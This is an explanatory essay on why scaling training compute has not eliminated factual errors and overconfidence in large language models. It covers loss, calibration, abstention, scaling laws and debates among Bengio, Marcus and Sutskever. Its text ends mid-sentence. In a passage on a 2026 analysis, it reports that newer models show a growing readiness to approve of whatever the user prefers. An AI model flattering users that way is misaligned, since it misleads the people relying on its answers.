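# Why more training compute has not resolved error and overconfidence in large language models

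## What training compute, error and overconfidence mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have trained successive generations with more and more computation. The models have become far more capable, but they still state falsehoods, often with more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Some researchers conclude that the training algorithms must be inadequate, because otherwise so much additional training would have removed the problem by now.

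Judging that argument requires care with its terms, because "more training" and "error" can each mean several things. The argument also tends to conflate how often a model is wrong with whether its confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

### The stages of training

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, which are typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

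The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. At each position the training algorithm looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

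If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.61. The algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole text. No step in this procedure labels sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

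Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text instead of responding to it. Given a question, it may well produce another question, as if continuing a quiz. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, it then learns from pairs of its own answers and a record of which one people preferred. Finally, *reinforcement learning* makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. In its now common form, a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the solution or code passes its tests.

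*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how the Allen Institute for AI divided compute between pretraining and post-training for an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens and two short follow-up stages on selected and on long documents together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). Post-training took about nine more days. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 4,700 GPU-days, compared with some 40,700 for the main pretraining run.

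### What "more training" can mean

For a standard model, pretraining compute is approximately $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed. Olmo 3 took about $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 5.5\text{ trillion} \approx 10^{24}$ operations. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits $D$ into the number of distinct tokens multiplied by the number of *epochs*, or passes over them. A developer can thus double the compute by doubling the size of the model, the amount of text, or the number of passes over the same text. All three use the same compute, but they differ in what the model can learn, because another pass over the same text adds no new facts.

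Training on the same text a second time is still useful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the run processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it processed 300. With a fixed stock of text, more compute eventually raised the loss. For 500 million distinct tokens, the fitted curves put the lowest loss at 5.3 epochs, and any further compute raised it, whether used for more epochs or a larger model.

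These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. The direction of the effect still matters because, as Xu and colleagues note, training compute is growing faster than the supply of natural text, which pushes developers towards repeating text. They also found that the penalty for having too little distinct text grows with model size, so a larger model is a poor substitute for more text when text is scarce.

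In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and the reward determines which of them become more likely. The effect of adding compute at this stage therefore depends on what the reward measures. Until recently, this stage used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

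In experiments on mathematics problems, Khatri and colleagues found that success rates levelled off as compute grew, and that the ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This lends some support to the view that algorithms can limit models in ways that longer training does not fix. However, the experiments measured the share of problems solved, not whether a model can identify the ones it failed to solve.

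All of these increases take place before anyone uses the model. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, chiefly for longer written reasoning. It leaves the parameters unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of tokens generated or lines of reasoning explored. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) distinguishes longer reasoning, which can only draw on what the parameters and the prompt already contain, from the use of a search engine or a test program, which brings in outside information. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes because it reasons for longer or looks things up, its users benefit, but the improvement is weak evidence about what additional training did.

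### Errors, hallucinations and abstentions

The simplest way to count errors is to ask questions that have a single correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a widely used test with 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the *error rate* is the share it answers incorrectly. The rest are *abstentions*, in which the model declines to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". A model can therefore lower its error rate without answering more questions correctly, by abstaining on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

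SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges it. For example, if a model is asked which Dutch footballer scored in a World Cup match and names the right player but tentatively adds a wrong one, the grader counts the response as an error. Because an error rate counts tentative and confident mistakes alike, it cannot measure overconfidence by itself.

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Other errors, such as spelling mistakes, are not hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

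Published "hallucination rates" are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, so its hallucination rate is the same as the error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test with 6,000 questions from professional fields, divides wrong answers only by the questions that the model did not get fully right. On this test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Under the first definition, its hallucination rate would be about 49%, which is 81% of the remaining 61%.

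### Calibration and overconfidence

Researchers judge whether a model's confidence is justified by comparing it with the model's accuracy over many answers, because counting errors alone does not show this. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A model is *overconfident* if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

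Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy within each bin. The invented figures below describe a model that answered 100 questions and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

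A calibration plot, also known as a reliability diagram, puts confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. All three points here lie below the diagonal, which is the mark of overconfidence. To summarise the plot in one number, researchers average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. This is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

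$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. In the example it is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 15 = 14.5$ points, or 0.145. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, a model that is too timid can have the same ECE as one that is too bold. The plot, or a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy, is needed to tell them apart.

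Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a leading model estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures, then had it try 87 of them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between these two figures, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

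The estimates were still somewhat informative. In a random pair of one problem the model resolved and one it did not, the resolved problem had about a 71% chance of having the higher estimate, compared with 50% for uninformative estimates. This ability to rank successes above failures is often called *discrimination*. Estimates that discriminate well but run too high still give some indication of which attempts are likely to fail, and simply lowering them may fix much of the overconfidence.

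A forecaster can make many errors without being overconfident. One who predicts heads on every toss of a fair coin, with 50% confidence, will be wrong about half the time but is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that has learned nothing about the language, and assigns equal probability to every possible text, scores perfectly on the calibration measure in their analysis.

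A more accurate model can also be more overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. As one such deep network trained, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy loss on those images got worse. It was choosing the right label more often but assigning worse probabilities. These results don't establish whether text prediction has the same effect. Still, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 recent language models, also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

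### Where to read a model's confidence

So far "confidence" has meant a single number, but a language model's confidence can be measured in at least three ways. One is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. When a service doesn't show these probabilities, or when the same answer can be worded in many ways, researchers can instead ask a question many times and count how often each answer comes up. OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, asking each question 100 times.

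A model can be well calibrated on tokens without being well calibrated on facts. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained small GPT-2 models and measured an expected calibration error of about 0.005 for their next-token predictions on familiar text. But most tokens in ordinary text complete a phrase or a grammatical structure, and comparatively few determine whether a factual claim is correct.

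A model also expresses confidence when someone asks how sure it is, and its answer can be badly off. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports on an experiment in which people and earlier chatbots had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right. It averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14.

The third is the model's behaviour, meaning whether it answers or abstains. A model that answers wrongly when it should have abstained is overconfident in this sense, even if it never gives a confidence percentage.

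In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o were much too extreme, so the researchers flattened them with a correction fitted on separate questions. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046. The corrected probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, and better than the model's verbal ratings on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". When the researchers then let the model abstain, both measures helped predict whether it would. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%.

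To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues isolated a pattern of internal activity in another model, Gemma 3 27B, that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model was working. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. At least in these models, then, an internal signal of doubt exists and influences whether they answer. When a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, the signal may be missing, or the model may require too little confidence before answering.

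However, the three readings can disagree. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found only a partial correlation between verbal and token-based confidence. The models in that experiment abstained on between 9% and 72% of SimpleQA questions, although every model abstained more often on questions it had previously got wrong. A claim that models are "overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reading is meant.

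### Two models on the same 100 questions

The difference between accuracy and error matters most when someone ranks models. Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while Model B answers 62 of them and gets 55 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 7 |
| Abstained | 0 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate | 40% | 7% |
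| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 40 of 40 (100%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| Correct answers among answers given | 60 of 60 + 40 (60%) | 55 of 55 + 7 (89%) |

A ranks first by accuracy, but it makes nearly six times as many errors as B. Whenever A doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one, while B abstains in most such cases.

OpenAI has published results for two real models that show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 33% for the newer model.

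These counts describe the models' behaviour but don't show what confidence percentages they would state. If A had attached a confidence of 60% to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, like the coin forecaster, and a user who read the percentages would know to be careful. Whether A should have answered depends on how much harm a mistake does. B gives 5 fewer correct answers than A and 33 fewer wrong ones, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 15% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

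Abstention sometimes removes more correct answers than wrong ones. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.7% when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain and the prompt encouraged caution, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly. Its error rate fell by 22.9 points and its accuracy by 33.7, which is a net benefit only if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. A model that abstained from every question would make no errors. Jackson and colleagues, whose index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, calculate that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. A lower error rate is evidence of better self-assessment only if most of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong.

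## The argument that adequate algorithms would have fixed the problem by now

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, and his doctoral student Edward Hu judged in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that further scaling was "unlikely to resolve" the factual errors and unpredictable behaviour of large models. They also wrote that scaling seemed to work really well, and warned researchers against building knowledge into AI systems in ways that make them harder to scale.

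Theirs is a forecast about one weakness. A stronger argument treats the survival of that weakness as proof that the training algorithms are inadequate.

### One network for two jobs

Bengio and Hu base their forecast on the design of language models. In their account, reasoning requires a *world model*, which represents how things work, and an *inference machine*, which uses the world model to find answers. In the game of Go, the world model is a few simple rules, but finding champion-level moves under those rules takes a very large neural network.

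The inference machine improves with size because it has to search an enormous number of possible answers for good ones. The world model should be compact, since a simple explanation of the data is more likely to hold in new situations, and a large network can easily overfit limited data. A language model uses the same network for both jobs. Making it big enough to find good answers may therefore make its world model needlessly complicated, so that it fits the training text but fails in unfamiliar cases.

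They explain overconfidence differently. A finite amount of data usually fits several world models, so a system that relies on only one can be confidently wrong. Suppose a learner has seen only that 2 turns into 4, which could mean doubling or squaring. If the next number is 3, a learner that has settled on doubling will answer 6 with certainty, while one that keeps both rules will split its confidence between 6 and 9.

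As a long-term remedy, Bengio and Hu propose separating the world model from the inference machine and using the world model to generate practice questions for the inference machine. Computers can generate such questions without limit, so even a very large inference machine would not run out of training material.

This diagnosis can be tested. If larger and larger single networks make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar questions, the conflict between the two jobs matters less than Bengio and Hu feared. They cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, as a sign that the conflict matters a good deal. Their reasoning does not depend on how many years developers have already spent on scaling.

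### The argument in three premises

The stronger argument rests on the record so far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of relying on neural networks alone, comes closest to making it. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (May 2022), he pointed out that billions of dollars had gone into the technology, training data had grown from megabytes to gigabytes, and parameter counts had risen from millions to trillions. The errors remained, which he thought might signal the need for a "fundamental rethink", though he conceded that scaling might still work.

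In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* that the large AI companies were repeating the same experiment with ever bigger models. Each model brought measurable improvements, he wrote, but none had solved hallucination.

Neither essay spells out the step from "it has not worked" to "the algorithm is inadequate". In full, the argument would be:

1. If the training algorithm were adequate, enough training would make errors rare and confidence accurate.
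2. Developers have done enough training.
3. Errors and overconfidence persist.

Therefore, the training algorithm is inadequate.

The form is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose the algorithm were adequate. Given premise 2, premise 1 would then imply rare errors and accurate confidence, which contradicts premise 3. Write $A$ for an adequate algorithm, $T$ for enough training and $F$ for a fixed problem, and the argument becomes

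$$(A \land T) \rightarrow F, \quad T, \quad \neg F \quad \therefore \quad \neg A.$$

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but without it the other two imply only that the algorithm is inadequate or developers have not yet trained enough.

Premise 1 also requires an adequate algorithm to have fixed both error and overconfidence, so the persistence of either is enough to reach the conclusion. The algorithm would be inadequate if it produced a model that seldom erred but was always certain, or one that often erred but had suitably low confidence. The conclusion does not identify which fault the algorithm has, although the two may need different remedies.

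For the argument to be valid, each word must also keep the same meaning throughout. "Adequate", "enough", "fixed" and "algorithm" each have several meanings, and the argument can seem stronger than it is if these shift from one premise to the next.

### Adequate in the limit, or at an affordable cost

An algorithm may be called adequate because its errors vanish as training continues without end or, by a more demanding standard, because they become rare with an affordable amount of training. An algorithm can meet the first standard and still fail the second at every budget anyone has tried.

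Consider a program that learns to multiply six-digit numbers purely by memory. It trains on correct products drawn at random and stores each one. When someone asks for a product, it looks up the answer. If it has not stored the answer, it makes one up and states it with complete confidence. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so there are $M = 900{,}000^2 = 8.1 \times 10^{11}$ possible questions. After $n$ training examples, the chance that a given question has never come up is

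$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/M}.$$

Leaving lucky guesses aside, this is also the program's error rate.

| Training examples | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9999% |
| 100 million | 99.99% |
| 10 billion | 98.8% |
| 1 trillion | 29.1% |
| 4 trillion | 0.7% |

If nobody had yet gone beyond 10 billion examples, developers would have increased training ten-thousandfold and the program would still get almost everything wrong. Its error rate tends to zero as training increases, and another 400-fold increase would bring it below 1%, but it would be natural to conclude from the results so far that the method does not work.

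The conclusion would then be false in the limit sense but reasonable in the cost sense. A child who knows the multiplication table and the procedure for long multiplication can, with enough patience, answer any of the 810 billion questions without having seen it before.

The program's overconfidence is much easier to fix than its errors. Suppose its developers add a rule to reply "I don't know" whenever the answer is not in storage. The program then gives no wrong answers, however much it has been trained, while its accuracy stays the same. More training would also have removed the overconfidence eventually, but only by removing the errors. Developers cannot add this rule to a language model, because it has no list of stored facts to check. Still, the example shows that overconfidence can persist through a great deal of training merely because nothing in the training addresses it.

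Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a similar distinction in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade. A *value function* estimates along the way whether the attempt is going well, so the model can learn from a mistake much sooner. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could achieve the same without it, "just more slowly", which would make the lack of a value function a problem of efficiency.

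His more fundamental complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows less, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. This complaint is also partly about resources, in this case data instead of money. But the supply of text is finite, so an algorithm that needs more text than exists will fail in practice, even if it would succeed with unlimited data.

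### How much training is enough

Premise 2 requires some amount of training that would count as enough, but Marcus gives only multiples. Growth from millions of parameters to trillions is measured from where developers started, so it does not show how much more is needed. In the multiplication example, a ten-thousandfold increase was far too small.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks back at a 2020 report on this question by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Cotra had no obvious way to find out how many AGI would take, so she averaged five plausible guesses, some based on comparisons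 with the human brain. Her forecast for AGI's arrival centred on the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late.

So even the people who took the question most seriously had to guess, and they were estimating the compute needed for general intelligence. Estimating how much would make errors rare or confidence accurate would need a separate basis. The openly documented model Olmo 3 took about $10^{24}$ operations to train, ten times as many as GPT-3, but we can't tell from that figure whether it is close to enough for either purpose.

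The answer also depends on the stage of training. Developers have been scaling up pretraining for many years, but large-scale reinforcement learning is recent. Sutskever, repeating what he had read on Twitter, said that companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, the failures Marcus described in 2022 came from models trained with a different mix of the two than developers use now.

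In the 2022 essay, Marcus calls it "inductive folly" to assume that a strategy which has solved a few problems will solve all of them. The same caution applies to his own argument, because failure at every scale so far does not guarantee failure at the next. Those failures are still evidence, particularly if each increase in compute brings less improvement than the one before. Premise 2 leaves out the rate of improvement, which is needed to judge whether this is happening.

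### What would count as fixed

In the strictest sense, "fixed" means that a model makes no errors at all. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe two kinds of model that never hallucinate. One always replies "I don't know", which makes it useless. The other has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, assuming that the text contains no errors, but no finite amount of text can guarantee that a model will learn this.

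Bengio does not expect perfection either, even from the new kind of system he is developing. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that neural networks will always make mistakes. He wants the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject questions it can't answer reliably. If "fixed" means zero errors, even this proposed replacement would not meet the standard in premise 1.

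Another possible standard is human performance. Marcus wrote in 2022 that if one of his children routinely made the errors that AI systems made, he would take the child to a neurologist immediately. Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten). He took Marcus to be arguing that ridiculous mistakes prove that a system lacks a world model, and that GPT would remain deficient until someone added one. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who also made mistakes. Alexander thought that people don't have neat world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate them when they work well.

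The exchange shows that conclusions drawn from comparing a model with a human depend on which human one chooses. A five-year-old's mistakes are a fair answer to the claim that no thinking being could err in this way, but they don't justify trusting a model with legal research, where the proper comparison is a competent lawyer who checks the sources.

The third possible standard is good calibration, which is compatible with frequent errors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Alexander compares a model that invents a name to a student who writes down anything in an exam. He argues that the model is giving its best guess and knows the guess is very unlikely to be right. If he is right, the model's internal estimate may be well calibrated, and its fault is answering without any sign of doubt. The experiments described earlier give this some support, since GPT-4o and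 Gemma had usable internal signals of confidence.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the error. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on an analysis that *Nature* covered in 2026. Researchers took 50 widely cited quirks and flaws that scientific papers had documented between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after publication. The newest models had almost or entirely stopped inventing academic references. But three tendencies had grown stronger, including a readiness to approve of whatever the user prefers.

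Any particular mistake is therefore weak evidence of a permanent defect. But the analysis may make the newer models look better than they are, because developers probably knew about widely cited flaws and could have targeted them. It also does not measure how often models err on ordinary questions or how confident they are when they do.

Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher quoted in the report, noted that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. This is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The total number of errors can rise while the newest models' error rate falls, and only the error rate is evidence of whether the training algorithm works.

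### Which part of training is at fault

"The algorithm is inadequate" could mean that the network has the wrong structure, or *architecture*, or that training pursues the wrong objective, uses the wrong data or rewards the wrong behaviour. Marcus has the broadest complaint. He told Communications of the ACM that the field is stuck in one corner of a huge space of possible AI models.

Others blame the training objective. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by OpenAI researchers and a co-author, argues that this objective would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. This is compatible with the MIT notes, because a model that learns from a limited sample has to fill in what the sample leaves out. The argument also implies that a better architecture might leave much of the problem in place.

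*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates how learning to imitate text could produce false confidence. A lawyer would never write in a legal brief that they don't know the relevant case law. A model that has learned to sound like a lawyer, but has not learned the precedents, comes closest to a real brief by inventing some. Training regularly reinforces whatever in the model produces such confident text. On this view, the problem is the algorithm's objective, which is to sound right, and the algorithm meets that objective well. Training the same model for longer would help it sound more like a lawyer, but would reduce the inventions only to the extent that it also learned more case law.

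Bengio's own diagnosis has moved in this direction. In 2023 he and Hu wanted to separate the world model from the inference machine. In the 2026 interview, he said that his alternative would work with any architecture and would require changing only the training objective and how the data is presented. He intends it to approximate a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many explanations of the data instead of relying on one. He still worries about settling too early on a single explanation, as he did in 2023, but his proposed fix is now much closer to existing practice.

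If the architecture is at fault, developers may have to start again with another kind of network, whereas a faulty reward may let them keep the model and change how they grade its answers. The argument's three premises give no reason to prefer either course.

### Positions at the end of 2026

Most public statements about the limits of scaling concern human-level intelligence, with reliability as one part of the case. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, is among the firmest doubters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes him as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. He favours systems that learn to predict a compressed, abstract description of the world instead of individual words or pixels. In September 2026 he again told an audience, at the Paris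 university Sciences Po, that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

Sutskever's position is more of a change, because he had helped to establish the case for scale. He now calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and says that the field has returned to an age of research. He told Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform everything.

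On the other side, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, and he has since raised his expectations.

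In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

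This record is strong evidence that current methods had not reached their limit, and a score of 94% leaves few errors on that test. It is less informative about the rest of the argument. FrontierMath measures correct answers to problems with known solutions, not whether a model recognises its failures or how often it misstates an obscure fact. Todd also attributes progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model work as an agent. His forecasts do not separate the contribution of additional training from that of the other factors.

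According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Marcus argues that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional software while telling the public that they are only scaling. The article mentions an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model makes requests and the software carries them out. But that figure does not measure how much of the work the software does, because it leaves out the model's parameters, which contain what the model has learned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still holds that clever new methods matter less than compute, data and the length of training.

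Some people take a middle position. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Marcus's view of what is needed has been fairly constant. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he answered "Probably so". His verdict on scaling has varied more. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (December 2025), he wrote that he had said scaling would never achieve general intelligence, and that it hadn't. Eleven months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he acknowledged an argument that reliability is improving, but replied that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. In that objection, "adequate" means affordable, and it could be correct even if more training would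 eventually make errors rare.

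## How slowly error falls as compute grows

Whether developers have done "enough" training depends on how fast models improve with it. For pretraining, researchers have measured this improvement using the cross-entropy loss. They train many fairly small models, record the loss of each, and fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates the loss to a model's size, the amount of training data and the training compute.

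### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a *power law*: multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. They fitted one formula each for parameters $N$, tokens $D$ and compute $C$:

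$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Each formula holds when the other resources are not the bottleneck. The constants are $N_c = 8.8 \times 10^{13}$ parameters, $D_c = 5.4 \times 10^{13}$ tokens and $C_c = 3.1 \times 10^{8}$ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations). Their values depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Because they are small, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and doubling the compute reduces it by about 3%.

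Taken literally, these formulas imply that the loss shrinks towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in their experiments.

Kaplan's team also concluded that developers should spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They attributed much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters and normally declines during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

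To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Their formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the *reducible loss*. Putting both models into the formula gives these values, which are rounded:

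| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

The first term, $E$, is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain at any model size and with any amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, or the unpredictability of what people write. Even a reader who knew every fact could not tell whether the next sentence will begin with "But" or "However". At $E = 1.69$, the model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 18%, compared with about 14% at Chinchilla's predicted loss. Most of the loss therefore comes from this unpredictability rather than from false beliefs, and a model whose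 loss fell to $E$ would not be making mistakes in the ordinary sense.

Later work has been more cautious about the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and disputed both the fitted values and their confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed a slight bend in the curve that the formula does not capture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because the slope can differ between ranges. The value of $E$ is especially uncertain because no one has trained a model close enough to the floor to observe it.

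### The price of halving the loss

The exponents make it possible to calculate what an improvement costs. Halving the penalty for finite size takes $2^{1/0.34} \approx 7.7$ times as many parameters. Halving the penalty for finite data takes $2^{1/0.28} \approx 11.9$ times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes

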